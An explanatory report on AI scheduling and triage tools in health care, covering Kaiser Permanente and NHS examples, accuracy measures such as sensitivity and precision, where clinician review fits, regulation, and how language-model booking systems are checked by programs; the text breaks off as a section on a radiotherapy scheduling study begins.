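# Clinician Review in AI Scheduling and Triage Tools: Design, Accuracy, Workload and Safety Evidence

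## What AI scheduling and triage tools do

AI scheduling and triage tools take a patient's request for care, estimate its urgency, and recommend or book the next step. The request may be a typed reason for a visit, a message, an online form or a call. Many of the tools are part of a patient portal, the secure website or app where patients read test results, write to their clinicians and make appointments. The recommender is the part of the tool that turns a request into a proposed urgency, destination or appointment. Licensed clinicians usually keep some role, which can range from approving every proposal to answering only the urgent ones.

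Kaiser Permanente, an American organisation that insures and treats its members, has two large examples. Its Southern California medical group launched the Kaiser Permanente Intelligent Navigator for 4.9 million patients in October 2024, according to Permanente Medicine's *AI-powered patient portal enhances access, safety, and patient satisfaction*. Its Northern California group uses a program called Desktop Medicine to sort portal messages before they reach a physician. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) reports 4.7 million such messages in five months of 2023.

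### Why health systems want them

Patients sent their clinicians 0.99 portal messages per patient per year in early 2020 and 2.50 in late 2025, according to HealthExec's *Portal messaging proves ‘an expansion of between-visit care’*. The figures come from a national count that Jane Long, Michal Mankowski and colleagues published in JAMA in June 2026, using records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics that run on Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. At those rates, a clinic with 10,000 patients would have received about 40 messages each working day in early 2020 and about 100 in late 2025.

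The messages came on top of telephone calls and office visits. Over the same years, calls fell only from 2.33 to 2.20 per patient, and visits rose from 2.37 to 2.77. Messaging may still have prevented some visits, because the study is descriptive and does not establish causes, as Mankowski told reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. The study's figures of 2.2 and 5.4 messages a year cover only patients who sent messages, but the announcement from NYU Langone Health, the researchers' own institution, omits that qualifier. About one patient in three uses messaging in the least socially vulnerable neighbourhoods, compared with roughly one in four in the most vulnerable, so a tool that works only through the portal will miss more of the second group.

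One response is to give clinicians paid time for the inbox, which an editorial published alongside the study recommended, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery* (2026). Another is sorting software, which appeals to health systems for more than inbox relief. Khang Nguyen, the physician who led development of the Southern California tool, expects part of its benefit to come from moving work out of the call centre and into self-service, according to TechTarget's *Kaiser's AI patient portal success hinges on quality checks*. Brian Hoberman, chief information officer of the Permanente Federation, argues in Healthcare Innovation's *Permanente Federation CIO Sees AI Impacting Care System Navigation* (2026) that nobody in an organisation of 350,000 employees can know all its resources, and that patients have to take extra steps as a result.

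In the National Academies' *Key Operational Characteristics and Functionalities of a State-of-the-Art Patient Scheduling System* (2019), staff of the US Department of Veterans Affairs complained that appointment types had grown so complex that they made schedulers' jobs harder and could worsen already high turnover.

### One request in an ordinary health system

A patient might write through the portal, "refill, and my chest has felt tight since last night". Who reads this message first varies by clinic. At a cancer centre in Alberta, Quinn, Caine and Petrovskaya (2025), in *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, found that the record system filters each message into one of two in-baskets, for advice or for scheduling. A nurse in a role created for this work then reads, triages and answers it. The portal doesn't make this clear to patients, who appear to think they are writing to their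 physician. In other clinics, a medical assistant handling refills or the physician between visits may read the message first.

How soon a clinician reads the second half of the example request matters a good deal, because the response after that is fairly predictable. Lee, Matthias and colleagues (2020), in *Insecure messaging*, gave 20 primary care clinicians an invented message from a patient with chest pain who was away from home. The clinicians agreed that a phone call was better than a written reply, and nearly all the replies they drafted told the patient to go to an emergency department. None of the study's four other test messages produced as much agreement. The clinicians also thought the portal was poorly suited to messages that raise several issues, and some said that patients cannot always tell what is urgent. One physician described patients who mention only as an afterthought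 that they get chest pain on the stairs. The example request has both problems, since it raises two issues and puts the serious one second.

Suppose a triage nurse phones the patient, asks about breathlessness and heart history, consults the physician, and concludes that a visit that afternoon is safe. The nurse passes the case to a scheduler, who has to find the right appointment type, clinician and length. Schedulers at the Mayo Clinic use decision trees for this step, according to the National Academies. Meanwhile, a medical assistant or pharmacist prepares the refill. The patient's one-sentence message has now taken up the time of four staff members, and the longest delay may well have been before any of them opened it.

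### The same request with a recommender

In Southern California, the patient opens the appointment-booking page and types the reason for the visit into a free-text box, where older portals offered a menu. The software combines the text with facts such as age and gender. Permanente Medicine lists chest tightness among the symptoms that can trigger an immediate connection to a clinician. *Transforming the patient navigation experience starts at the digital front door* (Nguyen) describes a similar example, in which a patient with chest pain goes straight to a nurse, who discusses the symptoms and directs the patient to an emergency department if necessary. The nurse does the same work as before, but the call comes while the patient is at the screen, and no medical assistant or scheduler has to notice the symptom first. If the nurse decides that a same-day visit is enough, someone still has to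 book it.

If the patient had typed only "refill", the tool could have offered a refill request without involving a nurse. Other requests lead to an appointment, a walk-in visit, a video or phone call, or a written exchange with a clinician. According to *Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026), an interaction counts as complete once the patient selects one of these options, even though nobody has treated the patient yet.

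In the Northern California program, patients write messages as usual, and software attaches labels from a list of 31 content areas before anyone opens them. The labels help decide whether a message goes first to a teleservice representative (call-centre staff), a medical assistant, a pharmacist or a physician. A message can carry several labels, so the example could be marked both "medications" and "emergent", the label for expedited review. Liu and colleagues counted 148,357 messages with exactly that pair, about 3% of the total.

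A regional team works through the sorted messages. Medical assistants and teleservice representatives resolved 21.4% of them, physicians on the team 7.2% and pharmacists 3.3%, according to the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *Kaiser Permanente’s Desktop Medicine team gets AI assist*. The remaining two-thirds or so went to individual physicians' inboxes. The software left more than a fifth of messages unlabeled, and Liu and colleagues list messages on multiple topics among those it still needs to handle better.

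A third kind of tool takes a patient's history before staff make a triage decision. *Healthcare leaders’ experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* describes software used in Swedish clinics that questions patients through an automated chat, then gives staff a report on the symptoms, their urgency and possible diagnoses. Staff make the final decision, with more information than one typed sentence provides. Hoberman would like a more ambitious tool for Kaiser, a conversational triage system that draws on each member's medical record, but he told a conference hosted by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a US government agency, that this "doesn't exist today", as Healthcare Innovation reported in March 2026.

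### Triage, care navigation and slot booking

Each of these products combines jobs that can go wrong separately. Triage means judging how urgent a request is. Care navigation means choosing the kind of care the request needs, such as a video visit, a specialty clinic or a refill. Slot booking means setting a particular time, place and clinician. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for evaluating such tools in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), notes that people sometimes use "triage" and "navigation" interchangeably, though triage specifically concerns urgency.

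For the patient with the tight chest, the triage answer is "speak to a nurse now". The navigation answer is a clinic visit for the chest and a pharmacist for the refill. The booking answer is 3:20 this afternoon. A tool can get any one of these right and the others wrong, so a single score for the whole product is not very informative. Lubell reports separately that the Southern California tool caught 96% of high-risk symptoms, that its navigation was 81.9% accurate, and that its adjusted rate of successful bookings was 53.68%. These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the three functions.

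The more dangerous triage error is undertriage, rating a request as less urgent than it is. For example, a message reporting chest tightness might be handled as a refill request and left until later in the week. Overtriage, rating a request as more urgent than it is, mostly wastes a nurse's time or sends someone to an emergency department unnecessarily. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, England's national urgent-care line, may overtriage deliberately when information is limited. This is a reasonable precaution for one caller, but across thousands of callers it increases demand on the services that receive them, and nurses busy with false alarms reach real emergencies later.

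Navigation errors become dangerous when a patient is sent somewhere the problem can't be caught, such as a refill queue where nobody asks about symptoms, or a video visit when the patient needs a heart tracing. By contrast, a patient with a stable rash who is sent to the wrong clinic needs a second appointment, and a plain refill sent to a physician takes a few minutes of the physician's day.

The main risk in booking is delay. If the nurse says "today" and the system offers a slot next week, the patient is no better off than if the triage had been wrong. A slot that is too short or in an inconvenient building usually means rebooking. The risk when a patient gives up halfway through booking is somewhere between the two, depending on why the patient wanted to be seen. These are inferences from how the steps work, not findings about how often patients are harmed.

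### The measures of accuracy

Published figures for these tools are easy to misread. TechTarget wrote that the Southern California tool can detect an urgent case 97% of the time. Nguyen gives 97.7% as the tool's "accuracy" on urgent cases, which is a different quantity, and Lubell gives its accuracy as 96%.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 40 of them are truly urgent. Evaluators decide which requests are urgent using a reference standard, which might be the verdict of two nurses who read every request. The tool sends an alert for some requests and not for others. An alert signals that a request may be urgent and needs a person now.

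| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| No alert | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly urgent requests that the tool flags. Here it flags 36 of 40, or 90%, and the four it misses are undertriaged. Specificity is the share of non-urgent requests that the tool leaves unflagged. Here it leaves 912 of 960 unflagged, or 95%, and the other 48 are overtriaged.

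Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly urgent, here 36 of 84, or 43%. A nurse who answers these alerts will find no urgent problem in the other 48, or 57%, even though sensitivity and specificity both look high. Those 48 false alarms are 5% of the non-urgent requests, so an overtriage rate means little unless readers know whether it is a share of alerts or of non-urgent requests.

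Accuracy is the share of all requests that the tool classifies correctly. In this example, it correctly classifies 36 urgent and 912 non-urgent requests out of 1,000, for an accuracy of 94.8%. Accuracy is almost useless as a measure of safety when urgent requests are rare, because a tool that never sent an alert would be right about all 960 non-urgent requests and score 96% while missing every patient in danger.

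Many tools first give each request a score, and staff or developers choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. The last measure, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is calculated from these scores rather than from the table. It is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen urgent request higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every urgent request scores higher than every non-urgent one.

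A tool might score two urgent requests 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-urgent ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The urgent request has the higher score in five of the six possible urgent/non-urgent pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. This is not the percentage of the tool's decisions that are correct, which depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the tool misses one of the two urgent patients. At 0.3, it catches both with no extra false alarms, but the AUC is still 0.83.

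## Deciding which steps a clinician reviews

A threshold determines which requests a tool flags, but designers must also decide what a clinician does with those requests and whether any clinician reviews the rest. Clinicians can write the tool's rules, label the cases it learns from, approve each recommendation before it takes effect, respond only to alerts, or audit a sample afterwards. Health systems often combine several of these roles and describe almost any combination as having a clinician in the loop.

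### Five places to put a clinician

Clinicians might write a rule that any mention of chest tightness goes to a nurse, which the software then applies as reliably at night as during the day. Such rules prevent errors that clinicians can foresee, but they miss a patient who writes "like a belt round my ribs" if nobody thought of that wording. A bad rule also fails in the same way for every patient it covers.

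Clinicians can instead read past requests and label each one urgent or not, and developers train the software on the labelled cases. This can prevent errors on phrasings that no committee would have listed. The software will also learn any mistakes the labellers share, and it will be weakest on problems that are rare in the training cases. The labellers don't see new requests once the tool is running, so they can't catch an error on a live patient. Neither can clinicians who label test cases, though their labels help to measure the error rate.

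A clinician who approves each recommendation before it takes effect can stop undertriage, overtriage and wrong destinations, but only if the request or record contains signs of the error and the clinician is paying attention. The clinician won't see what the patient left out, and will miss some errors that look reasonable on the screen because people tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking (automation bias). Approval also takes time, and a patient whose urgent request is waiting for approval is in the same danger as one whose request the tool rated too low.

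In the alerts-only arrangement, which the Southern California tool uses for urgent symptoms, a nurse or physician speaks to the patients whom the software flags. These clinicians soon recognise a false alarm, so the arrangement corrects overtriage well. An undertriaged request produces no alert, so clinicians never hear about it and mostly correct the less dangerous kind of error.

An audit lets clinicians find a bad rule, or a change in how patients describe their symptoms, before it affects many more people, although it comes too late to help the patients in the sample. The sample has to include requests the tool did not flag, because the undertriaged cases are among them.

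In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the tool flagged 36 of the 40 urgent ones and 48 non-urgent ones. These figures show how much reading each arrangement involves.

| Clinician's part | Requests read per 1,000 | Missed urgent requests that a clinician sees (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules or labelling cases beforehand | 0 | 0 |
| Approving every recommendation | 1,000 | 4, before anything happens |
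| Answering alerts only | 84 | 0 |
| Auditing 5% of unflagged requests | 46 | 0.2 on average, afterwards |

The audit takes little work but is slow to find missed urgent requests. At 1,000 requests a month, the tool would miss 20 urgent requests in five months, and there would be about a 36% chance that the audit had found none of them, so a few months without a detected miss are weak evidence that the tool is safe.

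### Who the "human in the loop" is

The person reviewing the tool's proposals may not be a clinician. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the "human in the loop" for a scheduling assistant at Duke's cancer centre is a New Patient Coordinator, one of the centre's front-line schedulers. A coordinator can notice that a proposal breaks the scheduling rules or that the named surgeon is on leave, but schedulers aren't trained to judge whether a rule is clinically wrong.

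In other products, clinicians define the protocols but never see individual cases. Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026), a document for NHS buyers, describes a product called Smart Triage that routes patients in line with "clinician-defined protocols". A patient can type in symptoms and get an appointment without any of those clinicians reading the request.

Descriptions of a single tool can also differ. NHS England is adding its own AI triage tool to the NHS App, which patients use to reach health services. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) reports that a clinician reviews a summary before the practice contacts the patient. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says the tool either directs patients to a service or passes information to clinicians who set priorities. When the tool directs patients to a service,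 it is unclear whether a clinician reviews that choice before the patient acts. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* says clinicians will review all of the tool's advice "during the trial" and can override it.

The rollout after the trial matters more, because NHS England plans to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every app user by April 2028. When a tool is said to have human review, buyers should find out who the reviewer is, when they see the request, what else they can see, and whether they can change the result.

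### Grounds for choosing

The most important consideration is how quickly a mistake could hurt someone. If it could cause harm within an hour, a clinician who works through a queue twice a day can't be relied on to catch it in time. For fast-moving problems, a sensible design lets the software raise a request's urgency without approval but lets only a clinician lower it.

Whether staff can undo the result also matters. A booking is easy to cancel, but only once someone notices the mistake, and the patient can't get back the days spent waiting. A clinician will notice that an appointment was earlier than necessary on seeing the patient, but one booked two weeks too late may go unnoticed until a doctor sees the patient in an emergency department.

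Message volume limits how much clinicians can review. Kaiser's Northern California group received 4.7 million portal messages in five months, or about 31,000 a day. If clinicians spent 30 seconds approving the label on each message, the work would take roughly 260 hours a day. Few organisations would pay for that, and the people doing it would probably stop reading carefully.

The last consideration is whether the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. A nurse who can open the patient's record, or phone them and hear how breathless they sound, has new evidence, while one who sees only the typed sentence the software saw can offer little more than a second opinion on it. UKNIP quotes Dennis Reed of the campaign group Silver Voices, who is concerned that people who are in pain or confused might misreport their symptoms to the NHS App tool. A nurse might solve that problem by phoning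 the patient, but not by rereading the same answers.

These considerations can conflict. When a request could become dangerous within minutes, the need for a clinician's review is greatest, but so is the risk of waiting for it. It helps to work through particular requests.

### A refill, a cancer referral and a weak arm

The first case is a patient who requests a refill of a blood pressure medicine they have taken for years. A day's delay will rarely cause harm, staff can easily correct a misrouted request, and such requests are very common. A prescriber already has to approve the refill with the medication record open, so having a second clinician approve the routing would add very little. The danger is a message that also mentions a symptom, like the earlier one about a refill and a tight chest, so clinicians would use their time better by auditing messages that the tool labelled only "refill".

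With a new breast cancer referral, by contrast, harm builds up over days and weeks, which leaves time for a check. A patient sent to the wrong specialist can be redirected, but only after another wait at a frightening time. The records may be spread over several hospitals, and a reviewer who can telephone the referring clinic can get information that the software can't. Referrals are few compared with portal messages, so it is practical for a person to approve every recommendation. A trained coordinator can probably do this where the scheduling rules are clear, provided that a nurse or oncologist takes the cases with a missing scan or an ambiguous report.

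If a patient types "my right arm went weak an hour ago", the cause may be a stroke, and treatment for stroke depends on how soon it starts. The tool should follow a fixed rule and tell the patient to call the emergency number immediately, without waiting for approval or offering an appointment. A nurse can come on the line while the patient does this. Some of these patients will only have slept awkwardly on the arm, but such false alarms are acceptable because calling off an ambulance is much easier than reversing a stroke.

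### Smart Triage and the case for booking without staff

Rapid Health, a British company, argues that general practices can do without routine review. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Smart Triage* calls the company's product the UK's only fully autonomous triage and booking system for GP practices. The patient answers structured questions online, by phone or at the reception desk. The software assigns one of five levels: Black for an emergency, Red for the same day, Amber for the next day, Yellow for within five days and Green for routine. It also checks for red-flag symptoms, including those that call for an urgent cancer referral under national guidance. The patient then chooses an appointment with a GP, nurse or other professional within that level's time limit.

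Smart Triage is marketed as AI but may be fairly conventional software. Suwar (2024), a doctor training in general practice, describes it in *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* as rule-based, with optional clinician oversight and no machine learning. Rapid Health's own document mentions "AI-enabled components" without explaining what they do.

Suwar also calls the decision-making customisable, but according to Rapid Health's document, the company maintains the clinical logic centrally and buyers can't modify it. Any correction or mistake the supplier makes in that logic therefore reaches every practice. Practices control only what happens after the result, such as which clinic or appointment type to offer an Amber patient. They can still introduce errors there, for instance by sending Amber patients to a clinic that runs only on Thursdays.

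Carmelo Insalaco, Rapid Health's chief executive, argued for the design in an interview with Digital Health. He said most online consultation products are forms that collect information, after which "some human has to do some work at the practice". In his view, adding such a form opens a new, unrestricted channel for demand, and the practice still has to process everything that comes through it.

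A fair comparison sets AI triage against the review that practices actually provide, which is often much less than a careful physician reading every request. Appointment requests made through the NHS App typically went to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor triaged them within 24 hours, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. A day's wait isn't safe for an urgent problem, and the person who reads the request may have no clinical training. Smart Triage takes three and a half minutes on average, according to the supplier's figures in Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026).

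### What happened at the Groves

The main evidence for Smart Triage comes from the Groves Medical Centre, a general practice in New Malden, on the edge of London. The practice introduced the product in October 2023, and an evaluation ran until February 2024. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, reports that Unity Insights carried out the evaluation and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of England's 15 health innovation networks, paid for it. The satisfaction figures below come from Suwar and the rest from Griffiths.

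| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a pre-bookable appointment | 11 days | 3 days |
| Share of patients booked for the same day | 62% | 19% |
| Share of requests that began by phone | 88% | 18% |
| Overall patient satisfaction | 93% | 89% |

The software allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinicians intervening. The practice also received 47% fewer calls at peak hours and delivered 8% more appointments a day without hiring anyone. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024) also reports that patients missed 14% fewer appointments. These results came in winter, when practices are usually at their busiest.

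The reported 69% drop in same-day appointments is a relative reduction, from 62% to 19%. Suwar reports a 32% reduction in same-day appointment requests at the same practice. The two figures may count different things, such as what patients requested and what the software booked, but they are too far apart to be used interchangeably.

Comparing one practice with its own past also can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. During this period, GPs moved from 10-minute to 15-minute appointments. If every appointment had become 50% longer while the number rose by 8%, the same staff would have been providing 62% more appointment time. Software alone is unlikely to explain that. GPs may have regained time they used to spend on triage, other professionals may have taken on more patients, or the longer slots may have applied only to some appointments. Longer appointments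 could also partly explain why 70% fewer patients needed a repeat visit.

A control group of similar practices without the software would have helped with all of this, and including several practices that used it would have shown whether the Groves was unusual. The evaluation shows that a practice can let software book nine in ten appointments through a winter while its waiting times improve. I think it is weak evidence that the software caused the improvement, and even weaker evidence about safety.

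The article in Building Better Healthcare goes further, stating that a study had for the first time proven such a system "safe and effective" from end to end. Unity Insights assessed acceptability, implementation, effectiveness and the effect on health inequalities. Neither Griffiths nor Building Better Healthcare reports a count of missed urgent cases, emergency admissions or patients harmed. Such a count would be useful for judging the fall in same-day bookings, since 43 fewer of every 100 patients booked now had an appointment that day. Many of them probably never needed one and had taken a same-day slot because that was what the 8am phone queue offered, but some may have needed it. Following these patients for a fortnight and counting emergency visits would help to tell the two groups apart.

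### The NHS App link and the reply to the supplier

In April 2026 Rapid Health connected Smart Triage to the NHS App, so that more than a million patients could describe their symptoms and book directly. Digital Health reports that more than 200 practices and practice networks, covering around three million patients, use the product. Health Tech World's report of the launch includes praise from Hatim Abdulhussein, a practising GP. His opinion is informed, but it shouldn't count as a second independent source because he is also chief executive of the body that funded the Groves evaluation.

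Sceptics have replied mainly that the evidence is limited. Shaw and colleagues write that fully automated triage is not widespread in the NHS and still faces uncertainty about regulation, safety and liability. They also say that final decisions currently remain subject to human review, which appears to conflict with how Rapid Health's product works. They add that research on AI triage at the first point of contact often describes hypothesised benefits, and that digital systems can save work at one step while creating it at another. They do not claim that staff triage more safely than software, and say that more research is needed to compare the two.

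Liability is a worry for any practice that switches off clinician review. The Medical Protection Society warned in June 2026 that patients could sue doctors and the NHS over mistakes made by AI tools, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026). The Royal College of Nursing wants qualified professionals to keep the final decision, UKNIP reports.

The evidence for the more cautious NHS tool is no better. NHS England says that a pilot in Sussex cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients took part, whether demand simply moved online, or whether the practice's total work fell. Clinician review doesn't make up for missing data on patient outcomes.

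On present evidence, automatic booking seems reasonable for plainly routine requests, but it is unclear how well the software separates these from urgent ones. Practices could learn much by having a clinician audit Yellow and Green ratings. This would leave most bookings automatic and preserve most of the benefit that Insalaco describes.

### Rules that depend on review

The law gives health systems considerable freedom to choose which steps a clinician reviews, but the choice can change which legal duties apply. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers clinics and other providers that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each communication must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication.

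Appointment scheduling falls outside the law's definition of clinical information, so an AI-written message such as "your visit is at 3:20" needs no disclaimer. A message such as "your chest tightness could be serious" needs one unless a licensed or certified provider has read it first. Review by a scheduler without a licence or certificate doesn't remove that requirement. The law doesn't cover software that only sorts incoming messages for staff, because the software generates nothing for the patient to read.

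The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at review when it decides whether software is a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, decision-support software escapes that category only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from devices.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or test results.
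3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on it.

A triage tool that advises patients directly doesn't meet the third criterion, because its user isn't a professional. Failing that criterion doesn't determine how the FDA will treat the tool, because the agency has separate policies for patient software and chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, found no new policy for symptom checkers or health chatbots in the version of the guidance issued on 6 January.

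Software for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify for the exemption, even when a professional uses it. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate as a device software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events for a professional to consider. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. Covington explains that the FDA doubts whether a professional can independently review a recommendation when the decision is time-critical, a term the agency has not defined. A supplier of software that alerts nurses to possible emergencies would therefore be unwise to assume that the nurse's involvement keeps the product unregulated.

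In England, health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025) told Parliament in *NHS: Artificial Intelligence* that AI-assisted triage in the NHS App would follow "stringent clinical safety standards". NHS software suppliers have worked under DCB0129, which applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160, which applies to the organisations that deploy their products. Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, to oversee hazard assessment. They require review of the system, so a tool can meet them without a clinician reading each request.

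The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems will have to design them so that people can oversee their operation and override their output. An appointment tool for general practice might count as emergency triage if its supplier intends it to handle messages like the one about the weak arm.

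## Turning a patient's words into an appointment

Whichever steps a clinician reviews, the software has to read the patient's text, look for danger signs, add age and record data, choose a destination, apply the clinic's rules, find a slot, show a reviewer the reason and book the appointment. Developers can build most of these steps from fixed rules or around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input, and anyone who can read the rule can see why. A language model can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

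### From free text to a destination

The first step turns a patient's sentence into data the rest of the software can use. Keyword rules would find "refill" and "chest" in the earlier example, but would miss a patient who describes a feeling like a belt round the ribs. A language model can probably handle both, provided developers limit what it may return. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025) gives the instructions for an appointment agent that must reply in fixed fields. The fields include an action (create, update, cancel or look up) and a date, which the agent leaves empty if the patient gave none.

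Keyword rules often return nothing when they fail, which staff can see, but the model's errors are more likely to look like valid answers. A patient who writes "next Friday" on a Thursday may mean the next day or the Friday after that, and either date fits the field. If a form has only one action field, a refill request could go through while the patient's mention of a tight chest is lost. On the phone, errors may arise before the model interprets the request. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many apparent reasoning errors start with a misheard medicine or a swapped digit. The paper comes from Hippocratic AI, a company whose software talks to patients by phone.

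Screening for danger signs should come before anything that could delay an urgent patient. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a prototype booking agent that checks each message against lists of English and Arabic patterns. If a message matches an emergency pattern, CareConnect sends a prepared reply without passing the message to the language model. This makes the response predictable, but like other keyword rules, it can miss emergencies described in words the patterns don't cover.

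The weaker alternative is to put the rule in the model's instructions. *OffTopicEval* (2025) includes a booking assistant whose instructions forbid it from giving emergency guidance and require it to direct users to 911. If nothing outside the model enforces the instruction, the assistant can fail by offering a routine appointment to someone who needs emergency care, in a friendly reply that looks normal.

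A third approach combines the two. CLARITY, a triage assistant on a Russian telehealth platform, calculates a single emergency score from word statistics, a list of critical words and a language model's assessment. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector catches 49% of emergencies and flags about 2% of other conversations, at a threshold chosen to limit the load on on-call physicians. The paper estimates that about 7% of conversations are truly critical, so in 1,000 conversations the detector would find about 34 emergencies and miss 36. Those 36 patients would depend on the standard red-flag questionnaire that every user sees. The paper also reports that the detector marked 7.4% of live cases as urgent, in line with emergency department figures, but this is weak reassurance because a detector can flag the right number of patients and still flag the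 wrong ones.

An ordinary database query can add the patient's age, medicines and past appointments, and it either returns the value or reports an error. A language model helps with clinicians' free-text notes. The main risk is missing information. A record may lack a heart diagnosis because the patient has no heart disease or because their cardiologist works for another health system, and the recommendation can appear equally certain in both cases.

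A lookup table can choose the destination, for example by sending every rash to dermatology. Staff can inspect and correct the table, but it handles a patient with three vague symptoms badly. CLARITY's language model instead lists possible diagnoses, picks a specialist for each and writes an explanation. Its first suggestion is right in 77% or 80% of cases (the paper gives both figures), and its top three have a recall of 96%. The 96% figure is useful only if somebody can choose sensibly among the three. A patient who follows a wrong first suggestion may not find out until they see the specialist weeks later.

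### From a destination to a booking

Clinic rules, such as "new patients don't start on Fridays", are usually already written down. Code can apply all of them to every request, but someone has to update it whenever a clinic changes a rule. A language model can take the rules in plain English, so a clinic manager could change one without a programmer, but the model can also miss a rule. *SCHEDBench* (2026) gave thirteen models scheduling problems in ordinary language and found that they largely failed to produce valid schedules. Rewording a problem could also change whether the result obeyed the constraints. These problems are harder than booking one visit, but the failures are relevant because a schedule can look correct and still break a rule.

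A language model adds little to searching a live calendar for a slot, but it is more useful for interpreting a preference such as "not mornings, and near my daughter's". If it suggested times without that search, it could offer a slot that doesn't exist or that someone has just taken. CareConnect gives each slot an identifier tied to its clinician, which prevents the model from pairing one doctor's name with another doctor's free time.

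The reviewer then needs a reason for the recommendation. If it came from a fixed rule, the tool can show the rule, but a language model's explanation is itself generated text and may not reflect what produced the recommendation. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not audit CLARITY's explanations for factual accuracy. Links to the evidence are better than a fluent paragraph. Scout, a chart-summary tool at Duke, links every claim to the record it came from, according to *Duke Health's answer to EHR information overload* in Becker's Hospital Review. A reviewer who follows the links can catch a misreading, but will find it much harder to spot a document that the tool never retrieved.

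The last step is writing the booking, and there is no good reason to treat the model's output as proof that it succeeded. A patient might hear "you're booked for 3:20" after the scheduling system has rejected the request, and find out only on arrival. Hippocratic AI's software queries the scheduling system during the call to confirm that the appointment exists, and repairs any mismatch. Mukherjee and colleagues report a booking error rate of 13.7% for the main model alone and 0.1% for the full system with its checkers. These are the company's own figures, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

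### Why the model proposes and a program checks

In several of these designs, a language model proposes an appointment and a program checks it. Proposing an appointment may require reading messy language and weighing preferences, which is difficult to write as rules. Checking the proposal is much easier. To confirm that two treatments are at least six hours apart, a program only has to subtract one time from the other, and it will do so correctly every time. The check also keeps working when a supplier replaces the language model.

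In CareConnect's tests, 179 of the model's 3,462 calls to other software were wrong. Hasan and colleagues report that automatic checks stopped all 179 before they reached the database. Checks can also help developers find the cause of errors. The checker in *R-ConstraintBench* (2025), a test of scheduling by language models, sorts violations by type, so developers can tell missed deadlines from overbooked resources.

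Alternatively, the model can translate the problem into formal constraints, and a solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying all of them, can find the schedule. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) tests this approach on problems such as arranging meetings among people with different free hours. The solver's schedule will satisfy every constraint it receives, but if the model leaves out that the patient can't come on Tuesdays, the solver may book a Tuesday appointment.

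Programs that check whether a model followed its rules also make mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an audit of 30 such programs. In 3,721 cases, about 65% of the discrepancies found, a model had obeyed a rule and then added a note that broke it. For example, one model avoided the letter "j" as instructed, then used the letter in a note saying it had done so. Restricting a booking tool's output to fixed fields largely removes this problem.

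The bigger limitation is that a checker applies only the rules someone has given it. Suppose an earlier step missed the tight chest and rated the request as routine. An appointment in three weeks, with the right clinician and during opening hours, could then pass every check. A person has to look for that kind of error, and is unlikely to find it without seeing the original message.

### A simulated year of radiotherapy

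*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a Johns Hopkins University study, is the most detailed test of this arrangement. It used ChatGPT to schedule cancer patients' radiotherapy. Many of these patients return every weekday for weeks, so each new patient affects the calendar for a long time. The study starts from structured patient data, so it tests how well ChatGPT applies clinic rules and finds open slots, but not how well it reads patients' messages.

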